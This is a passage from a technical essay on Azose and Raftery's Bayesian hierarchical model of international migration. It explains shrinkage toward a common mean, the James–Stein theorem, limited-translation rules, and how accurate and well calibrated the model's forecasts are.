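The rule has little effect on this average because most of the world's people live in a small share of its countries. In an earlier version of their study, *Bayesian Probabilistic Projection of International Migration Rates*, Azose and Raftery (2013) found that the 25 most populous countries held 75 per cent of the world's population in 2005–2010. The absolute values of these countries' net migration rates averaged 1.74 per thousand, against 5.31 for all countries. Low emigration rates in the largest countries can therefore balance very high immigration rates in a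 few small ones.

The average rate was positive because a minority of countries had very high rates, but the typical country did not gain migrants. Only about 39 per cent of all countries were net receivers (26 per cent of the least-developed countries and 43 per cent of the others).

Even so, the posterior distribution of λ peaks close to zero, despite its very wide prior. One likely reason is that λ describes long-run means estimated from 60 years of data, while the average of +1.8 covers only the last five. Migration to the Gulf states grew enormously over those 60 years, so their latest rates are probably well above their long-run means. Several European countries that now gain migrants were losing them in the 1950s.

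The model also gives less influence to countries with noisy records. Suppose the estimates from 187 countries' own data average zero, each with a sampling variance of 3.3. Another ten countries have volatile rates, with a shock standard deviation of 15, and their own estimates average 36 per thousand. The unweighted mean of all 197 estimates is +1.8. With a persistence of 0.5 for every country and a between-country spread of 4, the model estimates the common centre at about +0.4. This is lower than the unweighted mean because the model pulls the ten noisy long-run means strongly toward the others before averaging.

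A forecaster can also exclude places from the estimation of the shared distributions, using an option described in *R/run_mcmc.R* and intended for those that are small or have unusual patterns. The program still projects migration for the excluded places and pulls their long-run means toward the centre estimated from the rest.

Moving the centre somewhat would hardly change many forecasts. If λ were +1.8 instead of zero, the pooled mean of the invented country with a rate of −8 would move from −2.6 to −1.6, but for a country with an own-data weight of 0.95, the change would be only 0.1. This fits Azose's finding that fixing λ at zero hardly altered the predictions. The average projection moves toward zero mainly because the centre is much closer to zero than the extreme rates are.

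### The zero-sum correction

Azose and Raftery also apply a correction that makes projected net migration add up to zero across all countries. Without it, a simulated world could gain or lose people through migration, because the model draws each country's shocks independently. For example, the model does not link a wave of emigration from Mexico to higher immigration to the United States, although the two would usually coincide.

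For each simulated path, the program projects every country's rate one period ahead and multiplies it by the country's projected population to get the number of migrants. It then divides them by age and sex, using the most recent detailed breakdown available for each country. Within each age and sex group, it spreads the world surplus or deficit over all countries in proportion to their populations. Finally, it converts the corrected numbers back to rates and projects the next period.

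For a country's total migration y_c and population n_c, the correction is

corrected y_c = y_c − (n_c/world population) × world total of y

Dividing by n_c shows what happens to the rate:

corrected rate = rate − (world total of y)/(world population)

The last term is the same for every country, so it doesn't change the differences between countries. If a simulated world of 7 billion people has 1.4 million more immigrants than emigrants in a year, the correction subtracts 0.2 per thousand from every country's rate. A country at +8 moves to +7.8, and one at −8 moves further from zero, to −8.2.

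The correction therefore can't explain why both high and low rates move toward zero. It is also small, changing a country's projected rate by less than 0.2 per thousand in more than 95 per cent of cases. Azose and colleagues note in the bayesMig manual that the package's projection function leaves it out, so anyone who uses the package can see the drift toward zero without it.

### Nicaragua and Denmark

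Nicaragua has had net emigration since the 1950s, at a steadily increasing rate. Extending this trend would give even more emigration. Azose and Raftery's model gives a small probability to a further increase in this rate and a higher one to a move back toward zero.

Azose and Raftery attribute the move back toward zero to pooling. In the 2013 version, they wrote that the tendency "arises from the hierarchical nature of the model". In the 2015 article, they added that it reflects past trends, which affect each country's forecast through the shared distribution.

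An invented country with a similar history shows how pooling can reverse the direction of a forecast. Its rate starts at −1 per thousand and falls by 0.5 every five years, reaching −6.5 at the 12th observation. If its persistence is 0.9, the method from the previous section estimates a long-run mean of −8.5 from the country's own data. That is below the latest rate, so without pooling the model would project more emigration. With shocks of 1 per thousand, a between-country spread of 4 and a common centre of zero, the country's own estimate gets a weight of 0.64 and the pooled mean is −5.4. The latest rate is further from zero than this mean, so the model projects less emigration.

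Whether this is an improvement depends on why the rate was growing. Other countries' histories are useful for predicting future migration if emigration rose because of temporary conditions, such as a conflict or a wage gap that will close. But the country's own trend may be a better predictor if each wave of emigrants makes it easier for the next to leave. The model has no data on wages, conflict or migrant communities, so it can't be used to distinguish these cases. Azose and Raftery left out economic and political variables because forecasters can't predict them far enough ahead.

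Denmark was a net sender of migrants in the 1950s and has been a net receiver since the 1960s. Norway, Finland, the United Kingdom and Spain also changed from net senders to net receivers. In the model's median forecast, Denmark remains a net receiver for the rest of the century, but the probability that it becomes a net sender rises over time.

This probability rises because the expected rate moves closer to zero while the range of possible rates around it widens. With known parameters, the variance of the rate after h periods is

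σ_c² × (1 − φ_c^(2h))/(1 − φ_c²)

A hypothetical country has a latest net migration rate of +4 per thousand, a pooled mean of +1.5, a persistence of 0.8 and shocks of 1.5 per thousand. Its probability of net emigration is about 1 per cent after five years, 16 per cent after 25 years and 27 per cent after 90, although its expected rate never falls below +1.5.

### The gap between poor and rich countries narrows

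The pull toward a common centre also brings groups of countries closer together. The United Nations classifies countries as least developed on the basis of income, human capital and economic vulnerability. Adding Azose and Raftery's projected changes to the 2005–2010 averages gives the following rates per thousand:

| | 2005–2010 | By 2020 | By 2040 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-developed countries | −0.97 | −0.95 | −0.74 | −0.62 |
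| Other countries | +2.64 | +1.14 | +0.52 | +0.35 |
| Gap | 3.61 | 2.09 | 1.26 | 0.97 |

Nearly three-quarters of the gap between the least-developed countries and the others disappears by 2060, almost entirely because immigration to the others falls. The least-developed countries change little because their average starts close to zero. The unweighted mean of all 197 countries falls from about +1.8 to +0.1, as one would expect if the common centre is near zero.

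The change is also fast, with about two-thirds of the other countries' decline to 2060 happening by 2020, roughly what a persistence of 0.6 would produce. But the prediction intervals are wide. The 95 per cent interval for the change by 2060 runs from −4.54 to +0.14 for the other countries and from −2.78 to +3.55 for the least-developed countries. The model therefore allows for a gap that stays the same or grows.

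The gap between poor and rich countries narrows because the model treats all 197 long-run means as exchangeable. The model includes no information about income, so the narrowing is not a forecast that poor countries will catch up economically. A forecaster who expected poor countries to keep sending migrants to rich ones could give the two groups different centres, and the gap would then narrow less.

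Migration can also stay large while forecasts for individual countries move toward zero. Azose and Raftery project no clear trend in the average absolute value of countries' net migration rates. As old deviations fade, new shocks push countries away from their long-run means. The first invented country has an expected rate of −2.7 after 90 years, but its simulated paths have a standard deviation of 5 around that value. Its average absolute rate is then about 4.6. A forecast near zero may therefore mean that the direction of migration is uncertain, even though its size remains large.

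### How often countries switch between gaining and losing migrants

Historical changes of sign offer a check on this picture. Comparing 1955–1960 with 2005–2010, Azose and Raftery found that 46 per cent of countries had switched from net senders to net receivers or the reverse. They then compared the share that different methods projected to switch over the next 50 years or so:

| Record or method | Countries that switch |
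|---|---|
| History, 1955–1960 to 2005–2010 | 46% |
| Hierarchical model, to 2055–2060 | 46% |
| Gravity model, to 2055–2060 | 29% |
| Persistence models | None |

A persistence model assumes that the latest migration rates or numbers of migrants will continue. Joel Cohen's gravity model uses the populations of a country and the rest of the world to predict the country's immigration and emigration. In that model, a country switches between net immigration and net emigration only if population changes make one flow overtake the other.

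Forty-six per cent of countries switched between gaining and losing migrants, close to the 48 per cent or so expected if 39 per cent were net receivers at each date and a country's status at one date were unrelated to its status at the other. Knowing which countries once gained migrants was therefore little help in telling which would gain them half a century later. This supports some form of reversion and is strong evidence against projecting today's rates unchanged to 2100.

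Many rates are close to zero, where small changes reverse the sign. To check whether this alone made switches common, Azose required a rate of at least 1 per thousand in either direction before or after the switch. The model's projected share was still 46 per cent. The 2013 version projected 49 per cent, so the exact match with history is partly due to chance.

The hierarchical model's figure of 46 per cent is hard to compare with the other methods' figures because it includes switches caused by random shocks, while the persistence and gravity models produce one path per country without shocks. A persistence model with random shocks would produce switches too. The hierarchical model's median forecasts would probably show far fewer switches, since a median that approaches a long-run mean of the same sign never crosses zero. Denmark's median, for example, stays positive throughout.

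The historical figure comes from the data that Azose and Raftery used to fit the model. The match shows that the model can reproduce a feature of the past that they didn't fit directly, but not whether it can predict which countries will switch.

### The older United Nations rule

Before the UN adopted a probabilistic method for migration, it also projected a move to zero, but by a fixed rule. The 2012 revision of the United Nations Population Division's *World Population Prospects* generally kept net migration at its recent level until 2050 and then reduced it gradually to zero by 2100. It made an exception for refugees, generally assuming they would return home within five to ten years. In *Population Projections*, Kaneda reports that these assumptions together reduce migration from developing to developed regions from 2.6 million people a year to 2.1 million in 2050 and zero in 2100. The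 2015 revision moved the date for reaching zero to 2150.

The United Nations Population Division called its assumption that net migration would move toward zero "very unlikely to be realized" and said it couldn't predict migration so far ahead. It also noted that sending countries might become receiving countries, although its method projected no such switches before 2100. It therefore used zero as a conventional value for an unknown quantity. In Azose and Raftery's model, the centre near zero is estimated, and each country approaches its own long-run mean at its own pace.

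The two approaches can give very different populations even when both projected rates end near zero. The invented country's latest rate was −8 per thousand in 2005–2010. If the UN rule is simplified to a constant rate followed by a straight-line move toward zero, the country loses 8 per thousand a year until 2050, when the pooled forecast is already about −3.5. The UN rule projects more emigration until the early 2080s and less after that. Over the 90 years, the annual losses add up to 520 per thousand under the UN rule and about 340 under the pooled forecast, which is about a third less even though the pooled rate never reaches zero.

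## Which countries gain from the pull, and which lose?

Whether a country gains from pooling depends on how far its true mean lies from the common mean. For the invented country that was losing migrants, pooling moved the estimated long-run mean from −6 per thousand to −2.6. Even if the true mean is −6, the pooled estimate would be more accurate on average than the country's own estimate, which is very noisy. If the true mean were −10, pooling would make the estimate less accurate on average.

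### What James and Stein proved

James and Stein considered N unknown quantities with one measurement of each. The measurement errors are independent and normal, and all have the same known variance v. With m_c for the measurement of quantity c and S for the sum of the squares of all the measurements, their estimate is

estimate = (1 − (N − 2) × v/S) × m_c

The theorem states that if N is at least three, these estimates have a lower expected total squared error than the measurements, whatever the true values are. "Expected" here means averaged over the random errors while the true values stay fixed. The formula pulls toward zero, but the theorem also holds for any other point chosen in advance. The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* explains that if the centre is instead the average of the measurements, the theorem needs at least four quantities and N − 3 replaces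 N − 2.

The rule subtracts an adjustment from each measurement, and the proof compares two effects of doing so. The squares of the adjustments add (N − 2)²v²/S to the total squared error. But a measurement that is too far from zero by chance gets a larger adjustment, and on average this removes twice as much error as the squares add. The expected total therefore falls below Nv by the average value of (N − 2)²v²/S. With two quantities, N − 2 is zero and the rule changes nothing.

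The rule reduces total squared error most when the true values are close together. If they all equal the point toward which the rule pulls, the expected total is 2v, and it rises toward Nv as they move away from that point. With 197 countries, a between-country spread of 4 per thousand and shocks of 3, as before, the total falls by about 56 per cent if every country has a persistence of 0.8. It falls by only 5 per cent if persistence is zero, because the countries' own estimates are then already precise.

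Real countries don't fully meet the theorem's conditions. Shocks from wars are not normally distributed, though James and Stein state a similar result for a wide range of other error distributions. More importantly, some countries' records are much noisier than others'. Country models therefore give each country its own weight, and the theorem's guarantee of a lower total error does not automatically extend to them. They should still lower the total error if the shared distribution describes the countries reasonably well.

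Even where the theorem applies in full, some countries' errors can rise as long as the others' errors fall by more.

### The condition for a single country

To see when one country gains, let d = μ_c − λ be its true distance from the centre, and suppose again that the forecaster knows λ and τ. If the country's own estimate has a sampling error e, then

pooled mean − μ_c = w_c × e − (1 − w_c) × d

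Since e averages zero and has variance v_c, the expected squared error of the pooled mean is

w_c² × v_c + (1 − w_c)² × d²

Pooling reduces the noise in the first term but adds a bias toward the centre in the second. The country's own estimate has an expected squared error of v_c, so pooling helps if

(1 − w_c)² × d² < (1 − w_c²) × v_c

Dividing by (1 − w_c)² and substituting w_c = τ²/(τ² + v_c) gives

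d² < 2τ² + v_c

A country therefore gains only if its true mean is within √(2τ² + v_c) of the centre. With a spread (τ) of 4 and a persistence of 0.8, v_c is about 20.5 and the limit is 7.2 per thousand. If the true means follow the model's normal distribution, about 7 per cent of countries, or 14 out of 197, lie beyond this limit. With no persistence, the limit is 5.7 and about 15 per cent lie beyond it.

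More countries lose when persistence is low, but each loses little because its own data get nearly all the weight. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) in migrants per thousand.

| Estimate and true distance from centre | Persistence 0 | Persistence 0.5 | Persistence 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own estimate, any distance | 0.90 | 1.81 | 4.52 |
| Pooled, distance 0 | 0.86 | 1.50 | 1.99 |
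| Pooled, distance 4 | 0.88 | 1.65 | 3.00 |
| Pooled, distance 8 | 0.94 | 2.03 | 4.91 |
| Pooled, distance 20 | 1.30 | 3.71 | 11.39 |

Pooling can at best remove most of the noise, so a country's possible gain is capped, but its possible loss grows with the square of its distance from the common mean. At a persistence of 0.8, pooling lowers the average squared error from 20.5 to 7.5 for countries within the distance limit and raises it to 29 for those beyond it.

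*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* reports a simulation with the same pattern. Nine of the ten true values lay between −0.81 and 1.89, the tenth was 4, and every measurement had an error variance of 1. Over 1,000 simulated data sets, the James–Stein rule reduced the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates of all nine similar values. For the tenth, the average squared error rose from 1.08 to 2.04. The condition above predicts this split. The squares of the true values average 2.5, so the limit is about 2.4, and only the tenth value exceeds it.

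Efron and Morris note that when N quantities are pooled, the expected squared error for an outlier can reach N/4 times that of its own measurement. This happens roughly when the outlier's true value lies √N standard errors from the centre and all the others lie at the centre. Pooling then moves the outlier's estimate about halfway to the centre, creating a bias of √N/2 standard errors, which squares to N/4. With 197 countries, the expected squared error could be about 49 times as large. This extreme case does not apply to countries because the real differences among them raise τ and weaken the pull.

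### Why the losers are the real outliers

The limit applies to a country's true distance from the centre, which nobody observes, and an extreme record may be mostly noise. Efron and Morris faced this problem when estimating the prevalence of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest recorded rate was 29 per cent above what its age structure implied, but its standard error was 30 percentage points. Pooling reduced the excess to 3.5 per cent. The next city's excess fell only from 21 to 19 per cent, because its standard error was just 4 points.

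When a country's own estimate is 20 per thousand and its persistence is 0.8, the pooled mean is 8.8. If the shared distribution is right, the true mean is probably within a few points of 8.8, and the typical error is 3.0 for the pooled estimate and 11.6 for the country's own. If the true mean were 20, the typical errors would instead be 11.4 and 4.5. Under the model, this second case is practically impossible, because 20 is five standard deviations from the centre of the shared distribution.

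Within the model, the more extreme a country's migration record is, the more the forecaster expects pooling to help, so an extreme record alone is no reason to exempt the country from pooling. The forecaster needs information from outside the record to justify an exemption. A forecaster who can name the likely outliers before seeing any rates can no longer treat the countries as exchangeable.

Small oil states with large labour migration are the clearest example. Migrants make up more than 80 per cent of the population in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and young migrants have been the main source of population growth in the Gulf monarchies (Chaabna, Cheema and Mamtani, 2017, *Migrants, healthy worker effect, and mortality trends in the Gulf Cooperation Council*). Azose and Raftery's model gives such a state the same prior as Denmark, although anyone who knows that it has large oil revenues,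 few citizens and a workforce recruited abroad would expect high net immigration without looking at its past rates.

The oil state's own average may also be a poor forecast for 2100. An inflow of 20 per thousand a year would multiply its population by about six in 90 years. Many of the workers are temporary, and demand for them could fall with oil revenues. The state's true long-run mean may therefore be well below its historical rates, for reasons unrelated to migration in other countries. The common distribution fits this state badly, but the forecaster still has to decide what should replace it. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* sets separate limits for the Gulf states.

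Outliers also reduce the benefit for the other countries. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) makes this point about James–Stein estimators in general. Suppose six oil states have true means of 20 per thousand and the other 191 countries have a spread of 4. The oil states raise the estimated spread, τ, to about 5.2. At a persistence of 0.8, this raises the weight on each country's own data from 0.44 to 0.57. The other countries still keep about 94 per cent of their gain. The weaker pull reduces the oil states' typical error from 11.4 to 8.7, which is still nearly twice the error of estimates based only on their own data.

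### Limiting how far the model can move a country

In 1971 Efron and Morris proposed a compromise for quantities far from the centre, now known as the limited-translation rule. It uses the pooled estimate unless that estimate lies more than D standard errors from the country's own, where D is a number the forecaster chooses. Beyond that point, the movement stops:

movement toward the centre = the smaller of (1 − w_c) × |m_c − λ| and D × √v_c

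With D = 1, the country whose own estimate is 20, with a standard error of 4.5, gets a pooled estimate of 15.5 instead of 8.8. If its true mean is 20, the typical error is 6.4, compared with 11.4 under full pooling.

If a country is so far out that the cap always applies, the rule shifts its own estimate by D standard errors. Its expected squared error is then (1 + D²) × v_c, the largest possible for any country under the rule. The cap makes estimates less accurate for countries whose records are extreme by chance, because it leaves the estimates too close to those records. The table shows the gains and losses from the cap for countries with a persistence of 0.8, if the shared distribution is right and λ and τ are known.

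| Cap, in standard errors | Worst squared error, relative to own estimate | Share of average gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 100% |
| 1.5 | 3.25 times | 99% |
| 1 | 2 times | 93% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 times | 70% |

Capping the pull at one standard error appears to protect individual countries here while giving up little of the overall gain in accuracy. Efron and Morris likewise found in 1972 that a cap on the James–Stein rule limits the risk to individual quantities while losing a small fraction of the total reduction in error. In their later baseball data, a cap of about 0.68 standard errors kept 80 per cent of the expected reduction, but it made the largest actual error worse because it held that player's estimate closer to his unrepresentatively poor start.

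Koenker and Gu (2026), in *Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, connect the cap to a 1952 proposal by the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann. Under this proposal, the forecaster chooses the rule with the lowest average error under the prior, among rules whose expected error stays below a chosen limit for every possible true value. Hodges and Lehmann showed that this is equivalent to assuming that most quantities come from the prior but a small share come from some other distribution, and preparing for the least favourable one.

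The exact solution is the posterior mean under that mixed prior, and the limited-translation rule is a simple approximation to it. The rule gives a point estimate but no posterior distribution, so forecasters cannot use it alone to simulate a country's future paths. A forecaster who wants prediction intervals would do better to build the doubt into the prior, for instance by giving it heavier tails.

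### The total or one country?

Whether a lower total error is worth a larger error for one country seems to depend on who uses the forecast. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, describe two people who face the same three estimation problems with the same evidence. The person who wants the smallest total error should shrink the estimates, while the person who cares about each problem for its own sake should keep them separate. On their view, the best estimate depends on the user's goal as well as the evidence.

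The theorem on its own would justify pooling even unrelated quantities. Vassend and colleagues describe how Efron and Morris add the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the 18 batting averages, and the theorem's guarantee still holds. But a Bayesian who considers the quantities unrelated has no reason to pool them, even to reduce the total error. The expected total error then splits into separate sums, one for each quantity, and minimising each sum alone minimises the total. A shared prior expresses a belief that the true values are fairly close together.

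Forecasters who hold that belief about countries don't have to choose between the two goals, because the pooled mean minimises their expected squared error for each country as well as for all of them together. A Danish ministry that cares only about Denmark should still want the pooled estimate if it knows nothing that sets Denmark apart. The goals conflict when the user knows something about a country that the shared distribution leaves out.

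The United Nations needs projections for every country and may accept a few bad ones in exchange for many better ones. Planners in an oil state who are deciding how many homes and power stations to build get no benefit from smaller errors in 190 other countries.

### Should every country count equally?

James and Stein's total gives each country equal weight, so an error for Qatar matters as much as an equal error for China. Azose and Raftery also weighted countries equally when they evaluated their forecasts. They measured errors in migration rates because errors in numbers of migrants would have given heavy weight to a few high-migration countries. An error of 1 per thousand is 1.3 million people a year in a country of 1.3 billion and 2,000 in a country of 2 million, but it distorts both countries' population growth by the same proportion.

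Weighting by population can remove the theorem's guarantee. Suppose one country lies very far from the centre, at distance d. The James–Stein formula raises its squared error by about N²v²/d² and lowers the combined squared error of the others by about twice as much. Total error still falls if all countries count equally, but it rises if the outlier counts more than about twice as much as the average country. With 7 billion people in 197 countries, the average population is about 36 million, and China has more than 30 times that many people.

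Many of the largest countries, including China, have rates near zero and small shocks. With shocks of 0.3 per thousand and a persistence of 0.5, a country's own data get a weight above 0.99, so pooling barely changes its long-run mean. A population-weighted total would therefore make both the gains and the losses from pooling look small, and errors for the small oil states would almost disappear. Counting countries equally gives full weight to both those errors and the much more common gains in small countries with noisy records and ordinary long-run means.

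## Are pooled forecasts more accurate, and are their intervals right?

The gains calculated so far assume that the shared distribution describes the countries well. Forecasters can check this only by comparing pooled forecasts with what later happened. Azose and Raftery did so by fitting their model to the earlier part of the migration record and forecasting the later part.

### The test on 197 countries

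The record for all 197 countries ends in 2010, and Azose and Raftery held out its last 5, 15 or 30 years. In the 30-year test, the model had only six observations per country, ending in 1980. They scored each method by its mean absolute error, the average distance between forecast and outcome.

They compared the model with Cohen's gravity model and two persistence models, one that keeps each country's latest migration rate constant and one that keeps its latest number of migrants constant. The constant-number model is the most relevant benchmark because, for up to 35 years ahead, its projections are close to the expert projections the UN was publishing at the time.

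| Mean absolute error, per thousand | 5 years | 15 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical model | 3.24 | 4.76 | 5.12 |
| Constant rates | 3.57 | 6.74 | 7.17 |
| Constant numbers | 3.58 | 6.30 | 5.82 |
| Gravity model | 4.70 | 6.57 | 12.32 |

The hierarchical model was the most accurate in every test. In the 5-year test, its error was 9 per cent lower than that of constant rates, and in the two longer tests it was 29 per cent lower. It was also more accurate than the gravity model in every region and more accurate than the persistence models in most regions.

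The scores seem to average over all the held-out periods, so the 30-year column mixes forecasts for 5, 10 and so on up to 30 years ahead. Errors for the final period alone were probably larger. The evidence for averaging comes from the 15-year test, where 84.9 per cent of outcomes fell inside the 80 per cent intervals. That percentage matches 502 out of 591, which is three outcomes for each of 197 countries, but no whole number out of 197 gives it.

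Over 30 years, forecasts that held the number of migrants constant were much more accurate than those that held the migration rate constant. The hierarchical model's advantage was 29 per cent over constant rates but only 12 per cent over constant numbers. The likely reason is population growth. If a country's population grows by 2 per cent a year, a fixed number of migrants becomes a rate that is 45 per cent lower after 30 years. Keeping numbers constant therefore moves most projected rates toward zero without any statistical model.

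The test was also slightly easier than real forecasting because Azose and Raftery took the whole record from the UN's 2010 estimates, which include corrections to earlier decades that a forecaster working in 1980 wouldn't have had.

Researchers in Raftery's group later repeated the exercise for 200 countries with data up to 2020, starting forecasts in 2000, 2005, 2010 and 2015.

| Years ahead | Error, constant rates | Error, hierarchical model | Reduction | Coverage of 95% intervals |
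|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.02 | 3.44 | 14% | 93% |
| 10 | 5.33 | 3.86 | 28% | 91% |
| 15 | 5.16 | 3.49 | 32% | 92% |
| 20 | 4.77 | 2.91 | 39% | 94% |

The five-year row averages over four periods, while the 20-year row covers only 2015–2020, which may have been a calm period for most countries. The falling errors therefore don't mean that the distant future is easier to predict. Comparisons within a row are fair, and they show the model's advantage growing with the horizon, as expected from reversion over time.

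*Probabilistic Models for Human Migration Forecasting and Residency Imputation* (Welch, 2024) develops a version of the model that adjusts for age structure, since young adults migrate most. In the same tests, the adjustment narrowed the intervals slightly and left the errors almost unchanged.

### How much of the gain comes from pooling?

None of the competing methods in these tests includes reversion to a country's own long-run mean. The hierarchical model has both reversion and pooling, so we can't tell from its lower errors how much pooling contributes. Measuring that would require a comparison with the same autoregressive model fitted to each country alone, which Azose and Raftery do not report.

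Reversion could account for a large gain without any help from pooling. Suppose a forecaster knows a country's long-run mean and persistence exactly. Over h periods, the ratio of this forecaster's expected squared error to that of a constant-rate forecast is

(1 + φ_c^h)/2

The ratio approaches one half at long horizons, because a constant-rate forecast adds the randomness of the latest rate to that of the future rate. Halving the squared error lowers the typical error by 29 per cent, the same reduction that Azose and Raftery found in their longer tests. The exact match is a coincidence, but it means that reversion alone could in principle have produced the whole gain. The 39 per cent reduction in the later test exceeds this limit, perhaps because the test started from 1995–2000, when rates were unusually extreme.

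The algebra from earlier sections gives a rough idea of how much pooling should improve accuracy. The next table again assumes shocks of 3 per thousand, a between-country spread of 4 and a known persistence. As in Azose and Raftery's test, the forecaster has 11 observations for the 5-year forecast and six for the 30-year one. Each entry is the typical error for a forecast exactly 5 or 30 years ahead.

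| Method | 5 years, persistence 0.5 | 30 years, persistence 0.5 | 5 years, persistence 0.8 | 30 years, persistence 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 3.46 | 4.86 | 3.16 | 6.07 |
| Reversion, no pooling | 3.15 | 4.36 | 3.15 | 6.91 |
| Reversion, partial pooling | 3.12 | 4.10 | 3.06 | 5.45 |
| Reversion, complete pooling | 3.61 | 5.24 | 3.10 | 5.66 |

Pooling hardly affects the accuracy of five-year forecasts, because most of the error comes from a shock that no method could predict. Over 30 years, at a persistence of 0.5, two-thirds of the improvement over the constant-rate forecast comes from reversion and one-third from pooling.

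At a persistence of 0.8, the unpooled model is less accurate than repeating the latest rate. Six observations of such a persistent series are too few to estimate its long-run mean well, so the forecast often reverts to the wrong level. Pooling makes the model more accurate than repeating the latest rate. Even complete pooling, under which every country's forecast reverts to zero, is more accurate than no pooling.

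These numbers depend on the assumed spread and shocks, and on the shared distribution being correct. Given those assumptions, an unpooled model would probably have done nearly as well as the hierarchical model in the 5-year test, but noticeably worse in the 30-year test for countries with persistent rates.

### Studies that compare pooled and unpooled forecasts

The comparison closest to the migration model is a 2006 study by Brücker and Siliverstovs, which tried more than 20 estimators on migration to Germany from 18 countries between 1967 and 2001. Hierarchical Bayes was among the best, but so were fixed-effects estimators, which give each country its own constant and force all countries to share the other coefficients. The study therefore only partly supports the claim for which Azose and Raftery cite it, that a hierarchical Bayes estimator forecasts better than simpler ones.

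Fixed effects forecast clearly better than a single equation for all 18 countries that made no allowance for differences between them. They also did better than estimators that let every coefficient differ from country to country, which were mediocre. The German data therefore support borrowing some information across countries, but a forecaster could have been as accurate without a hierarchical model. Fixed effects also estimate each country's level from its own data, so the study doesn't particularly support pulling those levels together.

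Economists have compared pooling methods for longer than demographers have, mostly on growth rates. In 1987 García-Ferrer and colleagues used pooling to forecast annual output growth in nine countries. Among their models with fixed coefficients, the best used growth in the three previous years and leading indicators, which are variables that tend to change before output does. Mittnik (1990), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Pooled International Data*, found that a simpler model without past growth generally forecast better. The choice of equation can therefore change accuracy even when both models are pooled, which is another reason to compare pooled and unpooled versions of the same equation.

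Zellner and Hong applied Bayesian shrinkage to growth forecasts in 1989. Later tests of the same kind of model on 18 rich countries illustrate how pooled forecasts can be more accurate when records are short but lose that advantage as records lengthen. This happens because the bias from forcing countries to share a value stays the same while the estimates from each country's own data improve. This should be less of a problem for partial pooling than for complete pooling, because partial pooling gives a country's own data more weight as its record grows.

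*Forecasting with panel data*, by Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, includes tests on house prices and consumer price inflation. Empirical Bayes and combinations of individual and pooled forecasts performed best overall, and they rarely gave the least accurate forecast for any single series. The second result is reassuring for outlier countries, but the house price and inflation series have far more than 12 observations, and the forecast horizons are much shorter.

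### Flows between pairs of countries

*Probabilistic forecasts of international bilateral migration flows* (Welch and Raftery, 2022) applies hierarchical modelling to all 39,800 flows between pairs of the 200 most populous countries. The model forecasts the share of each country's population that will leave, then divides those emigrants among the other 199 countries. Welch and Raftery fitted it to flows from 1990 to 2015 and forecast 2015–2020, using only data that would have been available at the start of that period.

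| Method | Mean absolute error, migrants per flow | Mean percentage error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest flow continues | 1,000 | 79% | None given |
| Average past flow continues | 1,200 | 139% | None given |
| Hierarchical model | 1,200 | 76% | 93% |
| Gravity model | 3,000 | 1,565% | 86% |
| Gravity model with separate step for zero flows | 10,000 | 25,649% | 90% |

Welch and Raftery report that their hierarchical model had a mean absolute error 61 per cent lower than the gravity model's. But simply repeating the latest flow gave an error about one-sixth lower than theirs. The hierarchical model did slightly better on percentage error, which gives small flows much more influence. Its clearer advantage was that it produced intervals, which contained close to the intended share of outcomes.

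An average error of 1,000 migrants per flow adds up to about 40 million over 39,800 flows. The hierarchical model's errors add up to about 48 million, in a period when 96 million people moved. The average looks small because more than half of past flows were zero. Some of the largest errors were for Venezuelans moving to Colombia and Syrians moving to Turkey after political crises at home. A gravity model with a separate constant for each pair of countries did better than the two in the table, predicting the 2015–2020 flows about as well as the Bayesian models.

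This result is weaker evidence against pooling than it may seem. The test covered only one period ahead, which gives reversion and pooling little time to affect the forecasts. The model also pools countries' average emigration rates very lightly. Welch explains that the prior for those averages (on a logarithmic scale) has a standard deviation about three times as large as the one observed between countries. If sampling error caused half of the observed variance, a country's own data would get a weight of 9/(9 + 0.5), or about 0.95. However, the model uses one persistence value for all countries, a parameter that Azose and Raftery left unpooled.

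### Are the intervals the right width?

A forecast with a wide interval can be useful if the interval contains the actual value as often as its stated probability implies. Azose and Raftery therefore also reported coverage, the share of observed values that fell inside their intervals.

| Share of outcomes inside | 5 years | 15 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% intervals | 91.4% | 84.9% | 77.2% |
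| 95% intervals | 96.4% | 93.4% | 89.3% |

The 80 per cent intervals were too wide over five years and slightly too narrow over 30. The 95 per cent intervals were about right in the shortest test, but in the 30-year test 10.7 per cent of outcomes fell outside them, more than twice the intended share. The longer tests also had shorter records for fitting, so they can't show whether the longer horizon or the shorter record made coverage worse. Projections to 2100 extend three times as far ahead as the longest test, though they use twice as many observations.

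In the later test, the 95 per cent intervals contained between 91 and 94 per cent of outcomes, and coverage did not worsen over 20 years. But the intervals were very wide, extending on average 10.5 per thousand on each side over five years and 12.5 over 20 years, three to four times the mean absolute error. A planner in a typical country would learn little about future migration from intervals this wide.

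A mixture of calm and turbulent periods can make five-year intervals too wide at the 80 per cent level and about right at 95 per cent. Suppose a country's shocks have a standard deviation of 1 per thousand in nine periods out of ten, and 5 per thousand in the tenth. A normal distribution with the same overall variance has a standard deviation of 1.84. Its 80 per cent interval contains 92 per cent of the shocks and its 95 per cent interval contains 95 per cent, close to the coverage that Azose and Raftery found. The rare large shocks increase the variance, which makes the 80 per cent interval too wide in calm periods.

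### What pooling the variances does to coverage

Forecast intervals can have the right coverage on average across countries but the wrong coverage for most of them. Pooling the variances makes this likely. In the earlier example, pooling raised a quiet country's standard deviation from 0.3 to 1.6 and lowered a volatile country's from 10 to 8.7. If the true standard deviations were 0.3 and 10, the quiet country's 95 per cent interval would contain practically every shock and the volatile country's would contain 91 per cent. The average would be just under 96 per cent, close to the intended 95.

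India's migration rate varies less than this average. For its 1.2 billion people, the widened interval of about 3 per thousand in either direction ranges from a net loss of 3.6 million migrants a year to a net gain of 3.6 million. Persistence also affects the width of an interval, but Azose and Raftery report that the shock variance matters more. Because India is only one of 197 countries, an interval several times too wide would leave the overall coverage almost unchanged. Azose and Raftery may be right that migration in large countries is becoming more variable, but the coverage test can't confirm it.

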